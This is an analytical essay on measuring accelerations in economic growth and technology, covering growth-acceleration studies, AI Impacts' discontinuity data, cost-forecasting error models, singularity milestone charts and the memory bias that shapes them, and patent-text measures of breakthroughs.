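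Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 eight-year accelerations through the decade after each one. Income per person kept growing at 2% or more a year after 37 of them, grew by less than 2% a year after 16, and fell after the other 16. Nearly half of the accelerations had therefore faded. Nigeria, Algeria, and Trinidad and Tobago went from rapid growth to decline, and Brazil's boom from 1967 was followed by slow growth.

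Some of the 83 accelerations probably never happened. The largest is in Haiti, where growth supposedly rose from −2.3% to 12.7% a year starting in 1990, despite a military coup and an international embargo. Chance would produce others. An economy with constant underlying growth of 2% and yearly variation of 5 percentage points, which is common in poorer countries, would meet the two growth conditions at about one starting date in eight.

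The same thresholds miss gradual improvements. India is on the list for 1982, but according to *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations*, the method finds no acceleration there after the early 1990s, despite decades of strong growth, because the growth rate never rose by two percentage points at once and then stayed up for eight years. A 3.5% growth criterion also suits countries that are catching up, and would exclude most changes at the frontier, where income per person normally grows by 2% a year.

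Hausmann and colleagues found that most accelerations did not follow political change or economic reform, and that most reforms did not produce accelerations. External shocks, such as better export prices, tended to precede booms that faded, while reforms were more often followed by lasting ones. This last result calls for caution because Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found its results fragile when the sample or the measures changed. Pritchett (2016), in *Institutions, Growth Accelerations and Growth Collapses*, argues more generally that institutions change too slowly to easily explain sudden rises or falls in growth.

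In a 2014 paper on China and India, Pritchett and the economist Lawrence Summers studied what usually happens after rapid growth. They found that a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next, with correlations of around 0.3 or lower. Spells of growth above 6% a year typically lasted about nine years and usually ended with growth near the world average. This regression to the mean occurs because a country with unusually fast growth has probably had good luck as well as good policies, and the luck is unlikely to continue. With average growth of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, the best simple forecast for a country that has been growing at 8% is 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8%. China's growth after 1977 lasted far longer than this rule would suggest, so the rule is a poor guide to the rare cases that turn out to be real transformations.

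### Why a real acceleration can be invisible at first

An important change can also take decades to show up in national accounts. Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830, although James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. Steam's contribution peaked at around 0.4 points a year in 1850–70. Early engines burned a lot of coal and were worth using in only a few places, such as mines. Most of the benefit came later, with more efficient high-pressure engines, railways and steamships.

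This fits poorly with Bouscasse and colleagues' view that land became less important after 1760 mainly because of steam. Their own energy table shows that coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, when people burned it mostly for heat. Burning coal for heat may have begun to free the economy from the limits of land, and steam engines may then have completed the change.

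Electricity was nearly as slow. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared it with computers, whose effect on productivity economists were then struggling to find. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, and only about half by 1919. Owners had built their factories around one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with a large electric motor changed little. The gains were bigger when each machine had its own motor, because firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use cheaper, single-storey buildings. Firms usually waited to make these changes until the old factory wore out.

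These delays fit the American break in the 1930s, about fifty years after the first power stations. Philippon cites the economist Robert Gordon, who places much of the progress between 1928 and 1950 and attributes it to later improvements, including better machinery and much more electric power per worker.

People living through the early years of an acceleration could not have detected it with a break test. If growth varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, a lasting increase of 0.4 points takes about a century to become statistically significant, even if we know when it started. An increase of 0.02 points takes about 38,000 years. Crafts could measure steam's contribution to growth only because he had separate information on the number of engines, their cost and the fuel they saved.

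Long delays are therefore a good reason not to dismiss a new technology just because growth hasn't risen yet, but they aren't evidence that any particular technology will eventually raise it. Economists chose to study steam and electricity because they eventually transformed production, and there is no comparable list of inventions that people expected to do the same but that never did. Anyone who says that an acceleration has begun but isn't yet visible in the national accounts needs other evidence, such as falling costs, rapid adoption or firms reorganising their work.

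## Performance records of single technologies

Records of speed, size and cost can show a technology improving decades before it visibly affects national income. They can also show jumps, because a new machine may be far better than anything before it. The largest search for such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

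### How AI Impacts measured jumps

A jump measured in years of progress at the old rate is only as reliable as the estimate of that rate. For each new data point, AI Impacts chose a stretch of the earlier record and calculated the average rate between its first and last points. It assumed that progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and rarely looked for better-fitting curves. The method also subtracts the years that have passed, so a trend that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once counts as having no jump.

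This procedure found 88 jumps worth more than ten years, but some mean very little. Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes it to things other than better technology, such as the crew's experience and Columbus having found America by accident the first time.

The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she judged this herself, without a formula, and required a larger jump when the earlier trend was ambiguous. The Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but she did not count this jump as robust because that trend had hardly risen since the pyramids. She did count the tower's jump in the height of the tallest freestanding structure existing at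 the time, which was 54 years ahead of the trend. She counted only 20 of the 88 jumps as robust.

### Ten jumps worth more than a century

Ten events produced a robust jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BCE | Height of tallest structure | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
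| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
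| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The largest numbers come partly from very slow earlier progress. According to Grace, the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and then nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

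Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a fast ship took about nine days to carry a message of any length. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a jump in speed only for short messages. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power for their weight, but Grace found no clear evidence that they produced explosions more cheaply.

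Some jumps had as much to do with demand as with technology. The Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with roughly 10 miles for the previous record in the data AI Impacts used. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building.

AI Impacts found no clear increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced a robust jump of any size over ten years, seven happened by 1960. The two later ones were the superconductor of 1987 and the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper finished in 2009. Such a small collection can't show that jumps have become rarer, but it doesn't suggest that they are becoming more common.

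### Why the rates are an upper bound

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points produced one. These jumps accounted for about 14% of total progress in the average trend.

The yearly rate of jumps depends on how one averages. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean, which gives short trends as much weight as long ones. If one trend has a single jump in 50 years and another has a single jump in 5,000 years, their rates are 2% and 0.02% a year, and the mean is about 1%. Pooling the years instead gives two jumps in 5,050 years, or about 0.04% a year. Pooling all the years in the study gives a rate of only about 0.02%, but AI Impacts warns that thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence this figure.

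All these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and image searches for abrupt graphs. It also offered to pay for good examples, at $50 to $500 each according to Discover. The researchers then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump.

This kind of selection can greatly inflate the apparent rate of jumps. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that people correctly suspect jumps in 20 of those 30 but mistakenly suspect jumps in 40 of the other 970. A study of the 60 suspected trends would find a jump in a third of them, although only 3% of all 1,000 trends contain one. The bound is loose, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

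The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, and judged each one, mostly by reading its entry. He thought that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big" (24% of the list), and guessed that a third of those, or four technologies (8% of the list), would count as large and robust if someone studied them properly.

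A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies, seven of which Sempere considered likely to have had a big jump. The group had found jumps in three, all large and robust. If three-sevenths of Sempere's 12 big jumps held up, about 10% of the 50 technologies would have had one. This is a rough figure based on one person's reading, and Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Wikipedia's editors also choose notable technologies, so the rate for ordinary ones could be lower.

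The rates also vary with the type of measure. AI Impacts used the term "product features" for qualities that people value but that aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. It found 4.6 jumps of any kind per trend in product features and only 0.7 in the other trends. One possible reason is that engineers put less steady effort into improving these features. By contrast, when shipping lines competed for a prize for the fastest Atlantic crossing, the speed record rose in small steps.

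### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the assumed trend, as it does for the Great Eastern. This passenger ship, designed by the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for all ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships instead. This was reasonable because three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

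The navy's largest ship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, by an old formula that estimates capacity from length and width. That is growth of about 0.43% a year. In 1858, the Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons by the same formula. At the earlier growth rate, ships would have taken 419 years after 1855 to reach that size, not three, so the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the earlier trend.

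However, the growth of naval ships had been speeding up. A hyperbolic curve fits their record better: 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line. This is the superexponential formula from the section on the single accelerating curve, with B equal to 3. On this curve, the growth rate rises from about 0.14% a year in 1637 to 2.3% in 1855. The rule for the time left then gives 1/(3 × 0.023), or about 14 years, so the curve reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869.

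| Assumed trend, 1637–1855 | Years by which the Great Eastern was ahead |
|---|---|
| Straight line | About 1,800 |
| Exponential | 416 |
| Hyperbolic | 11 |

Using displacement, which is the ship's actual weight, AI Impacts puts the ship 407 years ahead of the exponential trend and 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic figure is small partly because that curve reaches infinite size in 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years ahead of it, however large the ship is.

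Neither curve predicted that other builders would take about forty years to catch up, with a longer ship in 1899 and one of greater gross tonnage in 1901. The ship ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it in 1864, and it then laid the second telegraph cable in the table. It was exceptional, but it did not make unlimited growth in ship size any more likely.

The hyperbolic curve also removes every jump of more than ten years in the navy's own record, including the eleven found in tonnage with the usual method. Those jumps may therefore have been part of a steady acceleration, much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions are in Roodman's account of world output.

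### Steady progress that appears as a jump

A record can jump even when every technology involved is improving gradually. Grace's best example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, which John Alcock and Arthur Brown made in 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a jump.

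The first planes could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic because they flew only a few hundred feet. Range and speed both increased over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed could not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown's plane could fly that far, and it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Its crossing added all the progress in aircraft speed since 1903 to the record at once, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

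The intercontinental missile had an even stricter threshold. After a short burn, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown ball, so it can reach a distant target only if it is moving fast enough when the engine stops. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assuming the best launch angle, the required horizontal speed is

speed = √(gravity × range / 2)

For a range of 2,600 kilometres, this gives about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* was 288 knots, set by an aeroplane in 1945. The first missile probably flew at around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts was unsure of the exact speed but could still be confident that the jump equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. For the jump to be smaller than that, the missile's horizontal speed would have had to be below 2,314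 knots, and it would have landed within 300 kilometres.

A jump wasn't inevitable, since aeroplanes could have reached similar speeds before missiles crossed the ocean. But Grace points out that a forecaster could have predicted it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a forecaster could have used simple physics to calculate the speed at which rockets would suddenly take the record.

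Four of the ten large events come from measures of speed across the Atlantic, which include a technology only once it can cross the whole ocean. A sudden jump in one measure is therefore a reason to look for a slower rise in another, such as range or reliability. If there was one, the practical change was still sudden, but the jump is weak evidence of a sudden burst of invention.

### Jumps and changes of pace

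Grace found that the rate of progress changed fairly abruptly at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The table gives the clearest examples.

| Measure | When the rate changed | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Soon after the printing press | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years |
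| Brightest artificial light | 1940s | About 0.5% a year | 90% a year |
| Airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Around the first jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Warmest superconductor | 1987 | 0.41°C a year | 5.7°C a year |

Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check. AI Impacts identified the changes by eye, without the tests for structural breaks that economists use.

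Nearly every sharp change in rate came with a jump, partly because of how AI Impacts measures jumps. If the temperature record for superconductors starts rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41, the first year brings as much progress as the previous 14 years. AI Impacts would record this as a jump of 13 years, even though only the rate had changed.

Of the 20 trends that had a jump of some kind, 14 (70%) had at least one that coincided with a change in the rate of progress. This doesn't mean that 70% of individual jumps led to faster progress, because many trends had several jumps.

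Faster progress may also be brief. If the land speed record had kept rising by 164 mph a year, it would have passed 1,600 mph within a decade, but it was only 763 mph in 1997. By the definition used for economies, its fast rise was a short burst. The improvement in the brightest lights was an acceleration, averaging 90% a year for 65 years, mostly thanks to lasers.

### Famous inventions without a robust jump

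Several famous inventions produced no robust jump in the measures that AI Impacts checked. After the printing press arrived, for example, the number of books produced was more than a hundred years ahead of its trend. But the data have only one point every fifty or hundred years, and the number had been almost as far ahead in some earlier centuries. The real price of books also fell sharply, but it had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The lasting change was that book production grew faster afterwards.

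AI Impacts examined penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses. American deaths from syphilis fell greatly, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely available. Doctors already had an effective drug, but it was terrible to take. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that patients could tolerate it, and AI Impacts found no good figures on tolerability.

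AlexNet, a neural network that made a famous advance in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest it entered. The comparison is weak because that trend is based on just two earlier years of results. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have put the amount of cotton cleaned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor. American cotton production grew just as quickly before the gin as after it.

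One reading of these cases is that people remember inventions for their effects and forget the earlier versions that made them possible. Sempere favors another, that the test is too strict. He thinks the robustness requirement excludes real jumps with poor data, and he finds it especially odd that the fall in book prices after the printing press doesn't qualify.

A reader of Sempere's essay made the more basic objection that a researcher with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from can make almost any development look continuous. European shipbuilders may have seen large ships improve gradually, but the ships were a complete surprise to the Aztecs. This is a good argument against using smooth trends to predict how much disruption a technology will cause, but it is less relevant to whether invention has become faster.

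### Ordinary variation in costs

A jump is easier to judge if we know how much technologies normally vary around their trends. Two large studies of costs measure this variation. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs and production of 62 technologies. They compared several forecasting rules by repeatedly hiding the later part of each record and predicting it from the earlier part.

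Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, gave the best forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. The two rules give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, with costs measured in logarithms, rose by about 2.5% for each further year.

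Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used 53 technologies to work out how large such errors should be. In their model, costs fall at a steady average rate but receive a random shock each year, and the effects of the shocks last. In its simplest form, the typical error is

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is how much yearly progress usually varies, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from the shocks that build up after the forecast, and the second from not knowing the true average rate. The full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other, which makes long forecasts less certain.

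We can apply this formula to the jumps that AI Impacts counted. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year, with a typical variation of 15 percentage points, and we have ten years of past data. One year ahead, the typical error is about 16 points, or 1.6 years of progress. A ten-year jump would be more than six times the typical error, so luck is a very poor explanation. If the next data point comes ten years later, the typical error is 67 points, or almost seven years of progress. Luck alone would then produce a ten-year jump about 7% of the time.

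If the technology improves by only 1% a year, with the same variation and the same ten-year gap, luck alone would produce a hundred-year jump just as often. So a very large jump in a slow, patchy record is weaker evidence than its size suggests, while a much smaller jump in a steady yearly record may be surprising.

Costs are also likely to change more smoothly than the records AI Impacts studied, because cost curves mostly follow products that many firms make and sell, while a speed or height record needs only one extraordinary machine. Long cost records are a biased sample, because people tend to keep them for technologies that succeeded.

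## Judgements of importance: milestone lists, patents and contemporaries

A speed record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the machine, but records of single machines can't show the pace of invention as a whole. Counting inventions requires deciding which ones matter, and researchers have left that decision to historians, later inventors and people living at the time. Their results range from runaway acceleration to a decline that began in the nineteenth century.

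### How the milestone charts work

The best-known claim of runaway acceleration comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that people replace their basic technical methods at an ever faster rate, and that before 2050 the growth of technology will appear "essentially vertical". He supports this partly with charts of history's great milestones. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one.

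One chart plots 27 milestones from a list by the forecaster Theodore Modis, reprinted in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018). The list starts with the Milky Way, ten billion years ago. Counting back from 2000, agriculture began 11,000 years ago and the first large civilisations 4,907 years ago, a gap of about 6,100 years. The gap is 314 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, and 45 between the transistor and the internet. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points slope down towards the present in nearly a straight line.

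Korotayev divided one year by each gap to get a rate, and fitted a curve:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity in 2029. Each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before it. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

### What fading memory does to a list

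The same pattern can appear when nothing accelerates. Suppose something important happens exactly every 25 years, and a historian in 2000 remembers recent events in more detail, so lists everything from the last 50 years, half of what happened 50 to 100 years ago, a quarter of what happened 100 to 200 years ago, and so on. The last column shows where Modis's real milestones fall, with a date on a boundary counted in the more recent row.

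| Years before 2000 | Events that happened | Share listed | Events listed | Modis's milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 2 | All | 2 | Transistor; internet |
| 50–100 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | Electricity and cars |
| 100–200 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | None |
| 200–400 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | Industrial Revolution |
| 400–800 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | Renaissance |
| 800–1,600 | 32 | 1/32 | 1 | Zero and decimals |
| 1,600–3,200 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 | Greek city states |
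| 3,200–6,400 | 128 | 1/128 | 1 | Writing |
| 6,400–12,800 | 256 | 1/256 | 1 | Agriculture |

The list includes only ten of the 512 events, and the typical gap between them doubles with each row. On Kurzweil's chart these ten events would slope down just as his milestones do, although the pace of events never changed. Modis's list has nine milestones over the same period, in nearly the same places.

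If the chance of remembering an event is inversely proportional to its age, the gaps between remembered events are proportional to the events' age. That gives Korotayev's formula, except that the date of the supposed singularity is the date when someone wrote the list. His date of 2029 is close to 2000, the year from which the list counts back.

This means the shape of the chart can't show whether fading memory produced Modis's list. The excellent fit can't show this either. The dates run from five years ago to ten billion years ago, which is about 31 doublings. If someone picked one date at random from each doubling, the fit on logarithmic scales would typically have an R² of about 0.995.

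The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists historical milestones in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. The list starts about 41,000 years ago with the spread of modern humans from Africa, and each later milestone is half as far from 2040 as the one before. He warns that he may have noticed only the patterns that suited him, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence.

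Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525 who thinks the great events are printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation roughly 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540. He suggests that societies may give about as much space in their history books to the period two to four lifetimes ago as to the period before it, which was twice as long.

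### Why agreement between lists is weak evidence

The usual defence of the charts is that different people's lists agree. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists, most of them with 15 to 20 events, and saw the same trend in the combined points. Korotayev has a stronger example in the lists of Modis and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow compiled their lists at almost the same time, from different sources and without knowing about each other's work, yet the lists show similar acceleration.

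Such agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's taste, but the compilers could all share a bias. Schmidhuber objects that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. Panov and Modis were also both looking back from around 2000, so fading memory would affect their lists in the same way. A better test would use lists compiled at very different dates, such as 1700, 1850 and 2000. These lists would all point to about the same singularity if the acceleration were real, but each would point to a date close to its own time if the pattern came from fading memory.

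The newest version of Modis's list is also less independent than it looks. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) combines the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, a Nobel laureate's list, a list that Modis had helped write, and 25 events from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. Four other scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing a list of the main milestones. This gave 128 events in total, and Modis counted the 56 that appeared at least twice as "major".

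He then grouped the events in a way that builds in acceleration. He sorted them into time bins that get geometrically wider further back, and in his analysis of the 56 major events, he averaged the dates in each bin to get a single date. If each bin were twice as wide as the next more recent one, the gaps between these averages would roughly double with each step into the past, whatever the events were.

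Modis concedes that fading memory could by itself explain the pattern. When someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He still argues that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for any event that important to have been forgotten.

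But a list can favour recent changes even if nobody has forgotten the older ones, because it may describe the older ones more coarsely. Modis's Renaissance milestone combines printing, the discovery of America and the scientific method, which took roughly two centuries. He divides the eighty years or so after the first nuclear weapons into three milestones: one for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, one for the internet and one for AI.

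### Opposite forecasts from the same milestones

Modis reaches a different conclusion from Kurzweil. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore a constant divided by that time. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to these values and concludes that complexity is now at its peak. The curve gives AI, which he dates to 2023, a value of 0.035. The next milestone should therefore come 1/0.035, or about 29, years later, in 2052, and the one after that in 2092.

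His peak, like Kurzweil's singularity, stays close to the present. In 2002, he thought the internet, then his latest milestone, was at the peak of the curve. He now puts the peak between the internet and AI.

These forecasts are hard to test because the forecaster also decides whether a milestone has happened. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written about twenty years after his original study, Modis says an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and took this as evidence for his own curve. But the first iPhone went on sale in 2007 and scientists demonstrated CRISPR gene editing in 2012, so another judge might have counted two milestones. Modis's curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he now thinks it came ten years early.

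Korotayev's formula, taken literally, predicts new milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, each as important as agriculture or the printing press. In a later chapter, however, he treats the date of the singularity as a point after which the pace of change will begin a long slowdown.

### A peak in the nineteenth century

A much longer list gives a very different result. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a reference book on the history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year by world population. The rate was highest in the decade around 1845, and the smooth curve he fitted to the data peaks in 1873. On that curve, the rate would fall below the highest rate of the Dark Ages by 2024.

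Most of this decline comes from dividing by population. The table gives the rates from Huebner's curve and the world totals they imply.

| Year | Events per year for each billion people | Events per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 21 |
| 1950 | 13 | 33 |
| 1980 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 (forecast) | 3 | 23 |

The worldwide number almost doubled in the century after the supposed peak. Between 1873 and 2000, the rate per person fell to a little over a third of its peak, but population more than quadrupled. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring how productive the average person is as an inventor, and Huebner is right that new ideas seem to have become harder to find. But technology as a whole depends on the total, because ideas are nonrival: one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it.

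The totals also have weaknesses. Editors have to fit history into one book, and if they gave each recent decade about the same number of pages, the rate per person would fall simply because the population was growing. The book also covers recent events in more detail, with 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner concludes that counting such minor improvements hides part of the decline, but the entries also show how unevenly the book treats different periods.

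His other measure, patents granted to Americans per head of the US population, peaks in 1916. According to Reason (2005), this rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its 1915 level by 1999. A low point followed by a recovery is poor evidence for a permanent limit on technology, Huebner's preferred explanation. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law also changed a lot over the period.

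The Adam Smith Institute also cites a 2012 study that found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and figures from *Human Accomplishment*, a book by the political scientist Charles Murray. As with the milestone lists, this agreement makes personal whim a less likely explanation, but the sources could still share a bias. Modern books of this kind rely on many of the same histories, and those histories may give the nineteenth century more space than it deserves.

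### Patents judged by later patents

A simple patent count gives a better coat hook the same weight as the transistor. Counting how often later patents cite each one can help distinguish them, but the American Economic Association explains that the US patent office did not record citations consistently until after 1947. Citations also depend on which earlier patents the inventor or examiner knows about and chooses to mention.

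Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the wording of patents instead. Their method has four main steps:

1. Convert the text of each patent into numbers that a computer can compare.
2. Measure how similar the patent is to earlier ones. A low similarity suggests a new idea.
3. Measure how similar it is to later ones. A high similarity suggests that other inventors built on it.
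4. Call the patents with the highest scores breakthroughs, and count how many date from each year.

A simple version of the score divides a patent's average similarity to later patents by its average similarity to earlier ones. A patent with an average similarity of 0.02 to earlier patents and 0.10 to later ones scores 5. A routine patent in an established field might have a similarity of 0.10 to both, and a patent for a strange idea that nobody followed might have 0.02 to both, so each would score 1.

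The breakthroughs came in three waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. In their earlier working paper, Kelly and colleagues report that their measures, which run from 1840 to 2010, strongly predict productivity. The middle wave fits well with the break in American productivity growth in the 1930s. Three waves in 170 years look more like a series of bursts than Kurzweil's single rising curve or Huebner's long decline.

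This method replaces the historian's judgement with the judgement of later inventors, who had practical reasons to build on some ideas and ignore others. It still misses inventions that nobody patented, and a change in how people write patents can look like a change in invention. According to Kelly and colleagues' online appendix, the patent text also comes from two sources, the patent office's website from 1976 onwards and Google's patent search before that.

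The results may also depend on how the computer compares texts. A traditional method, TF-IDF, compares texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare ones. It can therefore miss the similarity between two patents that describe the same idea in different words. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) compared several methods with people's judgements of how similar patents were, and found that modern language models did much better than TF-IDF.

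The newest patents can't be scored properly yet, because the later patents that would show their influence don't exist. If a score requires ten years of later patents, the newest patents that researchers could fully score in 2026 date from 2016. Scoring more recent ones early would make them look unimportant. This measure is therefore useful for comparing the 1880s with the 1980s, but it can't show whether the last few years are exceptional.

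### Adams's law of acceleration

People can judge their own period without waiting for later evidence, but they have often misjudged it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea of runaway progress back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on his rough estimate that the use of coal for power had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that rate, it would have grown about a thousandfold in the twentieth century. World coal output grew roughly sixfold, and better engines made up only a small part of the difference.

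In 1909, Adams extended his law to human thought. He assumed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before. If the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and its successor about four, and thought would reach its limit in about 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the limit would come around 2025.

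The later date has no sound basis, though it looks impressive now that many people expect AI to transform the world. Adams's result depends on his choice of units. If he had measured the mechanical phase as three centuries instead of 300 years, the next phase would have lasted √3 centuries, or about 173 years.

He was right to think that he lived in unusual times. He had seen the 1880s wave of breakthroughs, and American incomes were growing far faster than incomes had before industrialization. But he wrongly assumed that growth would keep accelerating. Von Foerster's population forecast for 2026 failed in a similar way.

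### Economists who expected stagnation

The classical economists Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill made the opposite mistake. Writing between about 1776 and 1850, while British industry was taking off, they all expected growth to end eventually in a "stationary state".

Ricardo argued in 1817 that as population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer soil. Suppose a worker needs 10 sacks of grain a year to live and produces 20 on the best land, which leaves a profit of 10. Once farmers also need land where a worker produces only 12 sacks, profit on that land is 2. Competition for the best land then drives profit there down to 2 as well, and the landlord collects the other 8 as rent. When the worst land in use yields only 10 sacks per worker, profits disappear, nobody has a reason to invest, and growth stops.

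Ricardo knew that machinery and better farming could delay this outcome but did not expect them to prevent it. His theory described most earlier history quite well. The evidence against it was also hard to see because British incomes were still growing slowly. When Mill published his own account of the stationary state in 1848, railways were already spreading across Britain.

The economist Alvin Hansen made a similar mistake in the United States ninety years later. In 1938, he argued that the country was losing its main sources of growth because its population was growing more slowly, it had no new territory to settle, and it lacked great new industries. But in the additive model of American productivity, yearly gains had begun to increase about five years earlier.

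### How to score such judgements

Famous mistakes are a poor sample because people repeat the most striking ones. A fair test would collect many opinions about the pace of progress, with their dates, and count both false alarms and misses. Both counts are needed because someone who called every decade from the 1800s to the 2010s exceptional would have missed neither of the breaks that Philippon dates to 1830 and 1930, but would have raised twenty false alarms.

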